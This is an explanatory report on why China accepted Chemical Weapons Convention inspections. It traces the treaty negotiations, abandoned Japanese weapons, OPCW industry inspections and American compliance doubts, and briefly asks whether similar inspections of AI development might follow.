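# China and Chemical Weapons Inspections: What Beijing Accepted, Why, and Whether AI Inspections Could Follow

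## The Chemical Weapons Convention and China's part in it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty, bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspections to check that members comply. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. China has been a member since the treaty took effect and, by its own account, has received more OPCW inspections than any other member. A white paper from China's State Council Information Office (2025), *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, put the total at 701 by the end of 2024. Inspectors made 508 of those visits to civilian chemical plants, and China was the first member to pass 500.

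In its *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025), the Chinese delegation to the OPCW said in November 2025 that China had received 33 industry inspections a year for three years running. The figure is surprising because the Chinese government guards its sovereignty closely and tells outsiders little about its armed forces. No foreign inspector counts its nuclear warheads, and the State Council Information Office holds that nuclear transparency should be voluntary, that each country should practise it according to its own conditions, and that openness about intentions and policies matters most at present. The Arms Control Association, an American policy group, observed in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) that the office's white paper gave only a limited glimpse of the reasons for China's large nuclear build-up.

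The contrast has limits, because in the same white paper Beijing also backs a binding protocol with verification measures for the biological weapons treaty, and an internationally verifiable ban on making fissile material for bombs. Governments have not concluded either agreement, so supporting them has not yet required China to give anything up. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, argues in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* that Beijing embraces transparency selectively and on its own terms. That seems a fair description of the chemical case too, although it doesn't explain what the terms were or why China found them acceptable.

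### What the Convention bans

Members of the Convention may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must destroy the weapons they own and any they abandoned on another member's territory. The duty to destroy abandoned weapons matters a good deal to China, where the Japanese army left large numbers of chemical shells at the end of the Second World War. Members must also destroy plants that once made chemical weapons or convert them to peaceful use.

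According to the OPCW's overview of its own work, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), members have destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they declared. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Fourteen members declared 97 former production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23. Four states remained outside the treaty as of September 2025. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither.

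Making sure that nobody starts again is a harder and more permanent task. Many of the substances that go into chemical weapons also go into medicines, plastics, inks and pesticides, so banning them outright would have closed down a large part of the world's chemical industry. The negotiators therefore tied the ban to purpose. A company may make a toxic chemical for a peaceful use, in suitable amounts, but the same chemical legally becomes a weapon when someone makes or keeps it to poison people. Inspectors can't tell the purpose of a chemical just by looking at a drum or a pipe, so the Convention requires governments to submit formal reports, called declarations, on the relevant plants and what they do, and then sends inspectors to check the plants against them.

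### The schedules and the unlisted chemicals

The Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are as weapons or weapon ingredients and how much civilian industry needs them.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that armies developed or used mainly as weapons. Nitrogen mustard is one exception. It blisters skin and lungs, but doctors have also used one form of it to treat cancer. At the end of 2024, there were only 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in the world (OPCW, 2025).

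Schedule 2 chemicals can be used to make weapons and also have some legitimate uses, though industry does not produce them in large commercial quantities. The usual example is thiodiglycol, which is one step away from sulfur mustard, the "mustard gas" of the First World War, and is also an ingredient of ballpoint-pen ink. *China Chemical Overview*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, mentions such ink and pesticides among the civilian products made from weapons ingredients. At the end of 2024, inspectors could visit 229 Schedule 2 plants.

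Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk for legitimate uses. One of them, phosgene, killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make polycarbonate, the hard, clear plastic in spectacle lenses. Inspectors could visit 374 plants under this schedule.

The largest group of inspectable plants is the "other chemical production facilities", or OCPFs. These are civilian plants that make more than set amounts of organic chemicals that appear on no schedule. A factory that makes hundreds of tonnes of aspirin would be one. The concern is that some of these plants have reactors and pipework that could make weapons ingredients instead. At the end of 2024, 4,441 OCPFs were open to inspection, about seven in every eight of the 5,072 inspectable plants worldwide. Because it covers OCPFs, the Convention reaches deep into civilian industry, and a country with many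 ordinary chemical factories has many plants open to inspection.

Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside the Convention, and the OPCW monitors members' declared transfers of scheduled chemicals.

### Who runs the OPCW

Three bodies divide the work. The Conference of the States Parties, made up of the convention's members, meets every year and makes the final decisions. It approves the budget and the number of industry inspections. It ordered 200 for 2024, and the inspectors carried out all of them. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the conference can suspend the rights and privileges of a member that breaks the rules if the Executive Council recommends it, can call for collective measures, and brings grave cases before the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, where China has a veto.

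The Executive Council has 41 members and supervises the organisation between conferences. Each member has one vote, and substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority. Who gets a seat depends partly on the size of a country's chemical industry and on political and security interests.

The Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors. It receives the declarations, plans the visits and sends out the teams. Sabrina Dallafior currently leads it as Director-General, and she spoke at the November 2026 conference. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China used a side event there to press Japan over the abandoned shells.

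The Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2025) told the Executive Council in July 2025 that China is the organisation's second-largest contributor and pays more than a fifth of its budget. In its November statement, the delegation complained that members now vote too readily on matters they used to settle by consensus, and that the organisation has become more political. Decisions can pass with a two-thirds majority, so China can be outvoted. It has opposed decisions on who used chemical weapons in Syria that went ahead anyway.

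### Four kinds of inspection

Weapons-related inspections cover declared chemical weapons, the sites where members store or destroy them, and the plants that used to make them. Industry inspections are routine visits to declared civilian plants to check the declaration and confirm that there is no banned production. A challenge inspection is a short-notice search of any place in a member's territory. Another member can request one if it suspects a violation, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop it. An investigation of alleged use looks into a report that someone has used chemical weapons.

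The OPCW has used these tools unevenly. It reported that by the end of August 2025 it had carried out 3,518 weapons-related inspections and 4,891 industry inspections, the latter in more than 80 countries. It had carried out no challenge inspections, because no member had ever asked for one.

China's 701 inspections therefore include no challenge inspections. Of the total, 508 were visits to civilian plants, and many of the other 193 concerned the Japanese shells. A Chinese report on the country's implementation of the Convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, attributed 100 of the 429 inspections up to the end of 2015 to abandoned weapons, and the OPCW counted another 13 such inspections in China in 2024. It is easy to see why Beijing admits inspectors to those sites, since China is the injured party and Japan has to pay for the destruction. Chinese diplomats regularly ask the OPCW to verify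 more of this work. The visits to civilian plants need more explanation, because there the inspectors are checking on China.

Beijing is much less receptive to the other tools. When it joined, it warned against the abuse of challenge inspections. It also objects to attribution, meaning a formal finding of who carried out a chemical attack. In March 2026, China's ambassador to the OPCW repeated that such work goes beyond what the Convention allows (Shen, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*). In practice, China has accepted regular, scheduled inspections at places it has itself declared.

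### From signature to 701 inspections

China signed the Convention on 13 January 1993, the day it opened for signature in Paris, and ratified it on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. The UN treaty record for the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* gives both dates and reproduces China's declarations. In them, Beijing supported the treaty's aims but said that other members should not use challenge inspections to look into security matters unrelated to chemical weapons. It also said that states that had abandoned such weapons abroad should destroy them. It wanted the Convention to promote trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes, and it wanted an end to export controls that conflict with the Convention. Chinese diplomats still make all of these points in The Hague.

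After signing the convention but before ratifying it, China began writing the domestic rules it would need. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, traces them to regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995 and a list of the chemicals in 1996. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology now handles the daily work. Provincial governments have their own agencies for it, as do some cities and counties where the chemical industry is concentrated.

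In its first declarations, in 1997, China reported that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme and had since dismantled it. American officials doubted this account for years. In April 2013 a Chinese ambassador said that China had received more than 300 inspections, according to NTI. The total was 429 at the end of 2015, 701 at the end of 2024, and 710 by March 2025, on the foreign ministry's count. A year later Shen said that there had been more than 540 industry inspections alone and that none had left an issue unresolved. That is consistent with other Chinese figures, since the 508 civilian inspections by the end of 2024 and the 33 that China reported for 2025 add up to 541. However, all these figures come from Chinese offices, as does the claim to first place.

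That claim is easy to believe, given the size of China's chemical industry. Arias (2019), then the OPCW's Director-General, said in a speech in China that the country's chemical sector had become the world's leading one and that China therefore hosted regular inspections. In 2008 China had 1,737 inspectable plants, about a third of the total across the Convention's members, according to a Chinese government report that NTI quotes. With that share, China would be near the top for inspections under almost any method of choosing sites.

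China's share of the inspections is smaller than its share of the plants. The 508 civilian visits amount to roughly a tenth of the 4,891 industry inspections the OPCW had carried out worldwide by August 2025. The dates do not match exactly, and China's share of the plants has probably shifted since 2008, but the gap is wide enough to matter. Inspectors seem to have visited China less often per plant than many other members, and its total, "more than any other", reflects the number of Chinese factories more than any special openness.

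The size of China's chemical industry explains how often inspectors come, but not why Beijing agreed to let them in. A large industry has more trade secrets to lose, so its size could just as well have been a reason to refuse. China has also had to keep filing declarations, running local offices and hosting inspectors for almost three decades, through long periods of bad relations with the United States and Japan.

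The first question is why the Chinese government accepted these inspections and still accepts them. The second is whether the same reasons could lead it to accept inspections of AI development. The OPCW already discusses AI, and China has encouraged this. It held a workshop with the organisation in Shanghai in 2025, with nearly 40 participants from 28 countries, and Shen announced another in Hangzhou for 2026. Those meetings deal with how AI might affect the control of chemical weapons. Letting foreign inspectors check China's AI industry would be a far larger step, and whether Beijing would take it depends a good deal on why it opened its chemical plants.

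## What China sought in the treaty negotiations, 1980–1993

China negotiated the Convention for more than a decade, and in August 1992, less than five months before it signed, its government still had not decided whether to sign. Its first listed objection was that the treaty would open too many ordinary chemical plants to inspection.

The talks took place in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body of about 40 countries that decided by consensus. Each year, its committee on chemical weapons revised a draft of the treaty, which diplomats called the "rolling text".

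### From accusations to a negotiating position

China had kept away from most arms control until it took its seat in Geneva in 1980. In *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, Medeiros (2002) describes China in the late 1970s as sceptical of non-proliferation treaties and somewhat hostile to them.

China's first statements on chemical weapons in these years were accusations. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *China Chemical Chronology* (2012), a digest of mostly news reports, reports that a Chinese diplomat told the UN General Assembly in October 1980 that the world should stop violations of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of poison gas in war. The diplomat was referring to Afghanistan and Cambodia. That December, China voted to send UN experts to investigate reports that Vietnam and the Soviet Union, then China's main adversary,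 had used chemical weapons. In 1982 it accused Moscow of chemical warfare in Afghanistan.

The chronology contains no Chinese statements at the Geneva conference before 1986. Chinese ministers told the UN General Assembly in 1982 and 1985 that the world should ban and destroy chemical weapons. Almost any government could have said the same, so it is hard to tell from these speeches what Chinese diplomats wanted in the draft treaty.

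From the mid-1980s, Chinese officials mainly argued that the United States and the Soviet Union should disarm first. In March 1986, Premier Zhao Ziyang called on both to destroy their chemical weapons. When President George H. W. Bush proposed phased cuts in 1989, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the two countries with the largest arsenals bore a special responsibility. In April 1990, Hou Zhitong, China's disarmament ambassador, more bluntly dismissed the two countries' efforts as a "vague expression of their intention" to give up part of their stocks over a long period.

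This demand was easy for China to make because it said it had nothing to destroy. Zhang Zai, who led the Chinese delegation to a conference of governments and chemical companies in Canberra in September 1989, said that China neither possessed nor produced chemical weapons. His statement was in the present tense, so it does not strictly contradict China's later declaration that it had once run a small weapons programme.

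The demand also resembled China's position on nuclear weapons, which China used as a reason to stay out of the talks. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, write that in the early 1980s Beijing offered to consider joining nuclear negotiations once the superpowers had halved their arsenals. By 1988 it wanted "drastic" or "substantial" reductions first. No statement in the chronology sets such a threshold for chemical weapons. China wanted the superpowers to take the lead, but it was already negotiating a treaty that would bind China too, and in December 1988 its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, hoped for one as soon as possible.

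Fan Guoxiang, who then led the delegation in Geneva, gave a fuller account of the Chinese position in April 1987. He said states should declare their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and destroy both under international verification. He wanted verification to be effective but also to protect commercial and technical secrets in the chemical industry. Fan presumably expected inspectors to visit civilian plants as well, since a weapons depot has no commercial secrets. In the summer of 1986, China had complained that the superpowers were deadlocked over verification. Fan's account meant that China had accepted the principle of international inspection ten years before the treaty took effect, and its later objections were about the terms.

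### The last year of talks

The General Assembly had urged the conference to finish the treaty in 1992, and the committee's German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, worked to that deadline. In February 1992, Hu Xiaodi of the Chinese delegation reviewed the major unresolved questions, including challenge inspections, the inspection of civilian industry, the Executive Council, abandoned weapons and the article on trade and development (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting*, 1992).

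China belongs to no group in the Conference on Disarmament, but in 1992 it worked closely with a number of developing countries. The conference's report on that year's session lists eight joint papers that China submitted on 4 June alone, each with ten or eleven partners. The partners included Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan. In late July, China and thirteen other countries proposed joint amendments to the chairman's draft. They had an old grievance, which Kamal (1989), then Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, described in *Some Particular Concerns of Developing Countries*. Many developing countries, he wrote, thought the negotiators were not fully reflecting their concerns.

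Von Wagner presented the final draft on 19 August. Two days later, Hou read out a statement as Beijing had instructed and asked the committee to put it on record. Hou listed six main drawbacks: the number of civilian plants open to inspection, the rules for challenge inspections, the lenient terms for countries that had chemical weapons, the size and cost of the future organisation, the weakness of the article on trade, and an ambiguous definition of chemical weapons that was open to abuse. Hou singled out only one provision for praise, the duty to destroy abandoned weapons.

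Hou said that the Chinese government still had to consider whether to sign, but that China would not object if the committee agreed to send the draft forward. Because the committee worked by consensus, an objection might have stopped the treaty there. Pakistan, also reluctant, refused to associate itself with any recommendation of the text but did not block it. Mexico supported the treaty but complained that real negotiation had ended once the chairman's second draft appeared, because the committee was keeping to a timetable.

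News reports made Hou's statement sound friendlier. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, relying on Xinhua, summarized it as general support for the draft with some reservations and did not mention that China might not sign.

The conference adopted the draft on 3 September, and Beijing's tone changed within weeks. On 22 September Qian said China was satisfied to be able to cooperate with the United States on the negotiations. By 12 November Hou had called the draft a positive step towards peace and security, and on 16 December Qian announced that China would sign. At the ceremony in Paris in January, Qian said the convention was "not perfect" and had drawbacks, "especially concerning verification". China hoped practice would correct them.

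Governments had not reopened the text between August and January, so Hou's list is a fair guide to what China failed to get. It is much harder to say why Beijing signed anyway. China had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, so the signature was part of a wider turn towards treaties that, as Gill and Medeiros put it, China had "lambasted for years". But they also wrote in 2000 that little was known about who and what influenced such decisions, and that Chinese writing tended to describe policy without explaining it. Their own case studies of decision-making cover the nuclear test ban, arms-related exports to Iran and military openness, and Medeiros's thesis covers nuclear weapons and missiles. The decision to sign the chemical treaty has had much less attention. The negotiating papers are better evidence of what China asked for, which can be compared with what it got.

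### Abandoned weapons

China's greatest success concerned the chemical shells that the Japanese army had left behind. A team of experts sponsored by the Japanese government confirmed in July 1991 that there were such weapons in north-east China. In February 1992 China gave the conference two papers, one with data on the weapons and one with proposed treaty language.

Hu introduced them on 27 February. Hu said China had so far found about 2.3 million abandoned chemical munitions and had destroyed or given preliminary treatment to roughly 300,000. It had also found about 120 tons of toxic agents and destroyed more than 20. Hu put the number of direct victims at more than 2,000. Hu admitted that most of the munitions were still underground and that nobody could verify the exact number without digging them up. Japanese researchers later arrived at a far smaller number of munitions.

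In the second paper, the Conference on Disarmament's *Proposals on the Issue of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (1992), the Chinese delegation argued that the state that had abandoned the weapons should be responsible for destroying them. It said that making the victim do so would be unjust and would encourage countries to leave such weapons behind in future wars. China wanted a new paragraph in the treaty's first article under which each member "undertakes to destroy all chemical weapons it abandoned on the territory of another State". The states concerned could work out the details themselves. China also proposed a deadline of five years after the treaty took effect for weapons already found by then, and two years from discovery for any found later.

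Japan's ambassador, Mitsuro Donowaki, answered the same day. According to the Conference on Disarmament's record, he said that the conference was not the forum for bilateral issues, which Japan was trying to settle separately. There were practical objections too. An abandoning state normally has no right to enter another country and dig up shells. If nobody could establish who left the weapons, or if the state that left them had not joined the treaty, a rule making the abandoning state responsible could mean that nobody destroyed them. Donowaki also warned that responsibility reaching back an unknown number of years would cause confusion, and said that Japan might agree to a cut-off date.

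The Japanese news agency Jiji reported this as a rejection, on the grounds that China had aimed the proposal at Japan. According to the official record, however, Donowaki promised to study the Chinese text and welcomed one part of it, under which the future organisation would help to destroy weapons whose owner was unknown or outside the treaty. Jiji also reported that China wanted abandoning states to pay for disposing of the weapons. The Chinese paper uses only the word "responsibility", though responsibility for destroying the weapons would probably include paying for it.

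In April, China's foreign ministry publicly demanded that Japan deal with the shells. Agence France-Presse reported that this was the first such demand. From June, Hou and a Japanese ambassador, Yoshitomo Tanaka, were the main advocates in the talks on this question, led by an Indonesian ambassador, Soemadi Brotodiningrat. Ten developing countries joined China in a UN working paper on abandoned chemical weapons (1992) that proposed amendments to the chairman's draft. Japan could no longer easily treat the matter as a dispute with China alone.

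China got its rule almost word for word. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper on the Chemical Weapons Abandoned by Japan in China* (2023) quotes a sentence from the Convention that opens with the same words as China's draft of February 1992. An annex goes further than that draft and requires the abandoning state to supply all the necessary money, technology, experts and facilities. The ministry repeats this wording when it describes Japan's duties. The Convention also allows a country to ask the OPCW and other members for help if the abandoning state is unknown or has not joined.

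Japan got the cut-off date it wanted, but 1 January 1925 was too early to help it, since its army had used and abandoned the weapons in the 1930s and 1940s. The treaty applies the ordinary ten-year limit for destroying chemical weapons rather than the short deadlines China wanted. The Executive Council can change that limit, which has mattered because the clean-up is still going on.

### Civilian industry

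China lost the main argument over industry. Hou said the draft would make an extremely large number of plants with no connection to chemical weapons subject to declaration and inspection. In Hou's view, this would cause grave difficulties for the chemical industry in developing countries and get in the way of inspecting the plants that mattered.

Hou called the plan to include nuclear and space chemistry "totally unreasonable". Some liquid rocket fuels are organic chemicals, so a broad enough rule on organic chemical plants would bring inspectors to sites where a government has military as well as commercial secrets to protect. The quotation in the news chronology omits "nuclear", which makes his objection look narrower than it was.

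The wide rule had strong backers. Ten industrial countries, including Germany, Japan and the United States, submitted a joint paper in May 1992 on "other relevant facilities", meaning plants outside the three schedules. Australia had already tried out an inspection at a plant that fell either into this group or under Schedule 3. But Iran complained that negotiators had abandoned an earlier risk-based system and now wanted to include almost every chemical facility. Pakistan argued that some of the routine inspections had become challenge inspections in disguise.

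Von Wagner, the chairman, argued in defence that inspectors would look harder where the danger was greater. The Conference on Disarmament also recorded his argument that the system was fair, because industrial states would bear most of the inspections and developing states would gain from more cooperation in chemistry. That was a reasonable forecast in 1992. But the rule was based on the number of plants, and as China's industry grew to have about a third of them, the burden that Beijing had opposed on behalf of developing countries fell heavily on China.

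The final text kept the wide category, now called other chemical production facilities, with no exemption for nuclear or space chemistry. But it exempted plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives, normally delayed inspections of the unlisted plants until the fourth year, and limited how many of these inspections a country can receive each year. It is unclear which delegations won these concessions, or whether China had much to do with them. Negotiators also agreed to review the whole inspection system for industry later, "on the basis of the experience gained", in wording quoted by the Acronym Institute.

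Beijing could cite that promise after signing, which fits Qian's hope that putting the treaty into practice would correct its faults. China was still pressing the issue in November 2025, when a statement published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for reform of the industry inspections.

### Challenge inspections

China worried more that other governments would misuse challenge inspections than that the inspections would burden factories. Hou objected that they would be extremely intrusive and come at short notice, and that the draft ignored the danger of abuse. He said the procedures lacked measures to protect secret sites unrelated to chemical weapons, and that any harm to a sovereign state's major security interests was unacceptable. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, reported in 1997 that China had hesitated over the treaty because it feared that others would use inspections to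 interfere in its domestic affairs.

Beijing may have been more flexible than Hou's language suggests. In February 1992 Donowaki said it was encouraging that the Chinese government was seriously considering a proposal from Japan and three other countries on challenge inspections. If Donowaki was right, China was at least weighing a compromise six months before Hou's statement.

Pakistan's Ahmad Kamal and France's Gérard Errera were the main advocates in the last round of talks on challenge inspections. Egypt proposed a safeguard against abuse and later said the draft did not adequately reflect it. Pakistan wanted the Executive Council to have a real role and said the draft left it "watching the challenge inspection proceedings from the side lines".

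The final text went against China. A country that fears an inspection request is abusive has only hours to persuade three-quarters of the Council to block it. The Convention's rules on managed access let the inspected country protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Convention also partly meets China's demand that a country which abuses the procedure pay for the inspection, since the Council must consider charging such a country but does not have to do so. China's declarations on joining showed that it was still dissatisfied.

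### Trade in chemicals

Developing countries wanted fewer restrictions on chemical trade in return for opening their plants to inspection. Hou complained that the article on economic and technological development did not expressly provide for removing discriminatory restrictions on chemical trade between members. Pakistan said export control arrangements such as the Australia Group should end once the treaty was in force.

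Von Wagner presented the inspections and the trade article as parts of one bargain. In exchange for industry inspections, members would promise to review their restrictions on chemical trade, aiming to remove them for countries that fully complied with the treaty.

That is roughly what the Convention says. Members must not keep restrictions on trade with each other that are incompatible with their obligations, and they must review their national rules. But each government carries out its own review, and the text does not mention the Australia Group, so China did not get the end to the controls it had asked for. It has since tried to interpret the article as broadly as possible. In its *Position Paper on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls peaceful use of chemistry, and international cooperation in it, an inalienable right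 under the Convention.

### The destruction of existing stocks

In 1992, Hou revived the old demand that the superpowers go first, this time as an argument about timetables. Hou objected to the order in which countries would destroy their weapons, the possibility of extending the deadline, and the permission to convert some weapons plants to peaceful use instead of destroying them. Hou said all this harmed the security of countries without chemical weapons.

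Pakistan pointed out that countries with chemical weapons could keep as much as 55 per cent of their stocks until the seventh year of the ten-year destruction period, and might then get five more years, while countries without them had to renounce them on the first day. Iran wanted the most lethal weapons destroyed first.

Von Wagner replied that without some room for exceptions, a country that missed the deadline for technical or financial reasons would automatically break the treaty. He added that any extension would bring more inspections and more openness. The Convention kept the extension, the order of destruction and the option to convert.

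Hou also complained that the draft did not make these countries pay for the inspection of their own weapons and weapons plants. That complaint looks overstated against the final text, which makes countries with chemical weapons pay for the verification of storage and destruction unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. Iran had found a narrower gap, which applied where two countries checked each other's stocks under a bilateral agreement. The new organisation would only supplement those checks, and all members would share the cost of its supplementary work.

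China's suspicion about the timetable was justified. The Convention's final deadline for destroying chemical weapons, with the full extension, was 29 April 2012, and the United States missed it by more than eleven years.

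## China's declared weapons programme and the American doubts about it

China declared a small past chemical weapons programme to the OPCW and said it had no chemical weapons of its own left. American officials doubted this account, and they still decline to certify that China complies with the Convention, but their reasons have changed almost completely. In 2003 they accused China of keeping a hidden stockpile. Now they say that Chinese military scientists are studying drugs and toxins that could serve as weapons.

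### What a member must declare about its past

A country that joins the Convention has 30 days to send in its first declaration. The country must list the chemical weapons it owns, any others on its territory, and any it has supplied to or received from another country since 1 January 1946. It must also name the tear gases and similar agents it keeps for riot control.

The same starting date applies to weapons plants. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2022) reproduces the rule, which requires a member to declare any production facility it "has or has had" since then. The member must give the plant's location, the chemicals it made, the dates and the tonnage, and say whether the plant made the chemicals, filled them into munitions, or did both. It must also declare laboratories and test sites that existed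 mainly to develop chemical weapons.

Members must then close the plants in stages. They must immediately stop all work except what is needed for the closure. Within 90 days they must put each plant out of action, for instance by disconnecting equipment and cutting rail access. Inspectors compare the site with the declaration, can install seals and monitoring instruments, and keep returning until the member has destroyed the plant. The original members had ten years to destroy their plants. A member could instead ask the Conference for permission to convert a plant to peaceful use, but inspectors kept a right of access for ten years afterward.

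Inspectors have much less to work with when a country got rid of its weapons before it joined the convention. They can examine an empty building and read in the declaration how many tonnes a plant made. But they can't count shells that no longer exist, so they depend largely on the country's own records to learn what happened to the plant's output.

### What China declared

The Arms Control Association's spring 1998 update, *States-Parties and Signatories to The Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists China among eight members that had declared production facilities. The Chinese government acknowledged an offensive programme, but not every listed government had made weapons. Japan was included because of the plant where Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had made nerve gas.

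The United States, Russia, India and South Korea were the four members that had declared plans to destroy stockpiles. China was not among them, which fits its account that it had dismantled its programme before ratifying the Convention.

The Arms Control Association did not say how many plants China had declared. But the OPCW's worldwide figures show that members have destroyed or converted every plant they declared, which must include China's. The figures do not show how many China destroyed and how many it converted.

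Even the date of the declaration is uncertain. The U.S. State Department says that China submitted its initial declarations in 1998, but other accounts give 1997. The 30-day deadline expired at the end of May 1997, so China was late if the 1998 date is right, though the department may be referring to a later instalment.

The public knows so little because of the OPCW's confidentiality rules. A member can classify the information it hands over, and OPCW staff may not then release it without that member's consent. One good reason for this is that a description of a nerve agent plant might help someone build another. The OPCW applies the rule so strictly that for years its public documents attributed South Korea's stockpile to "a State Party", although the Arms Control Association had named the country in 1998.

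Other member governments receive the declarations on condition that they keep them confidential. American officials who call China's declaration incomplete have therefore presumably had access to it, but outsiders can't check their criticism against the text. China could end part of this secrecy by publishing its own declaration. It usually emphasises a different part of its history. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) introduces the country as a victim of chemical weapons that has always advocated a complete ban.

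Zhang Zai said in Canberra in 1989 that China neither possessed nor produced chemical weapons. His statement and China's later declaration could both be true only if China had stopped production and disposed of its stocks by then. The production dates in the declaration would show whether production had stopped, but not whether the stocks were gone. Other governments can look up those dates, but the public account of the declaration doesn't include when the programme ended.

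### The charge of a hidden stockpile

The Pentagon was questioning China's account by 1999. The most specific public accusation came in July 2003 from Paula DeSutter, then the assistant secretary of state for verification and compliance, in testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China. In that testimony, *China's Non-Proliferation Policies*, she said that China had an "advanced chemical weapons research and development program", had not acknowledged the programme's full extent, and possessed "a moderate inventory of traditional CW [chemical weapons] agents".

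If that was right, China was breaking the central rule of the Convention and had lied in its declaration. But DeSutter named no site or chemical and gave no tonnage. Most of the testimony was about missile exports, with only a few sentences on China's own chemical weapons. The only supporting fact in those sentences was that China's large chemical industry could make many chemicals with both civilian and military uses, which is also true of the industry in Germany or the United States. DeSutter hoped that more inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals would ease some of the concern, which suggests that American officials were also worried about activity in civilian industry that they could not see.

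The United States made its claim about China four months after invading Iraq. It had invaded partly because its intelligence agencies were confident that Iraq had chemical weapons stocks, which nobody ever found. The Iraq case is a good reason not to accept an unexplained American assessment from 2003 on authority alone, though it does not show that the claim about China is wrong.

Within about two years the State Department had narrowed its claim. In its 2005 compliance report it judged that China kept a capability to mobilise production of chemical weapons, meaning that it could start making them if it decided to. The department said it had too little information to tell whether China had an active offensive research programme, although DeSutter had called that programme "advanced". A capability to mobilise is also a much weaker charge, because a country with a very large chemical industry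 will have most of that capability whether or not it plans to make weapons.

The U.S. State Department's 2022 report no longer mentioned a Chinese stockpile or a capability to mobilise production, and it did not explain why. The department says it tries not to repeat older information in these reports, so the omission does not amount to a withdrawal, and the classified version might contain more. But the same report includes a long account of a mustard gas programme that Burma ran in the 1980s and never declared, so an allegation's age evidently does not exclude it. The most likely explanation is that the American agencies lost confidence in their 2003 claims about China, and the 2005 wording also suggests this.

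The State Department has been less forgiving about biological weapons. Its *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) says that China had an offensive biological programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, names production sites in Beijing and Lingbao, and complains that China has never disclosed any of it. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and its members have only a political commitment to report past programmes. The chemical treaty legally required China to declare any past programme, and China did acknowledge one. This may partly explain why the historical charge has faded for chemical weapons but persisted for biological ones.

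### Why the United States will not certify China

The current American charge appears in an annual report required by Condition 10(C), which the US Senate attached when it approved the Convention in 1997. The president must certify to Congress which countries on an intelligence watch list are complying and describe the problem with each of the others. The president can therefore decline to certify a country without the United States finding that it has broken the treaty.

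The U.S. State Department said in 2022 that it "cannot certify" that China has met its obligations under the chemical treaty, a finding it said it first reported in 2021. It reached a more serious finding on Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria, certifying that they were not complying. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) accordingly named those four as the countries that had failed to uphold the treaty.

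The Washington Times (2025) wrote that China "appears to be violating" the Convention, which is stronger than any of the State Department wording it quoted. The department's general compliance report uses "violation" only where the department has reached a determination, and "compliance concern" where the facts or the law remain uncertain.

The concern is about pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins. Pharmaceutical-based agents are medical drugs, or chemicals like them, that could incapacitate people. The best-known example is fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, and both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties cover them. Armies have lawful reasons to study both kinds of substance, since they need painkillers and anaesthetics for the wounded, and antidotes in case an enemy uses a poison on their troops.

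The American description of the Chinese work has changed over the years:

| Report | Drugs | Toxins |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Scientists at a military institute had shown interest in military uses and were making and testing such agents | Military medical institutions were identifying and testing potent toxins |
| April 2024 | The same interest, now with fentanyl as an example | Research organisations were conducting and directing military research on animal venoms and marine toxins |
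| April 2025 | The military itself had shown interest in funding development and production | Much the same, with "venoms and other toxins" |

The middle row comes from the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), and the last from passages that The Washington Times quoted. The sentence added in 2025 is the most serious. The department had previously written about the interests of scientists at one institute, but it now said that the Chinese military had "expressed interest in funding the development and production" of these drugs for a range of operational uses. Producing them for use as a weapon would plainly break the Convention. But expressing interest in funding this work does not mean doing it, and the quoted passages do not claim that China has produced any such weapon.

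The 2025 findings cover the Biden administration's last year, but the Trump administration published them. It said in the U.S. State Department's general report that it would keep assessing compliance in line with its own approach to arms control. It's hard to tell from this how much weight it gives the Chinese case, but it has continued to press Iran. The United States' *National Statement* (2025) to the OPCW that July called Iran's non-compliance a grave threat and referred to leaked Iranian documents about such drugs.

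The 2025 findings may still have been the latest in May 2026, when the Congressional Research Service updated *China* (2026), its briefing on nuclear and missile exports. The briefing mentions no general compliance report later than the 2025 edition. But the general report leaves chemical matters to the separate report for the Senate, so this is only weak evidence about whether the chemical findings have changed.

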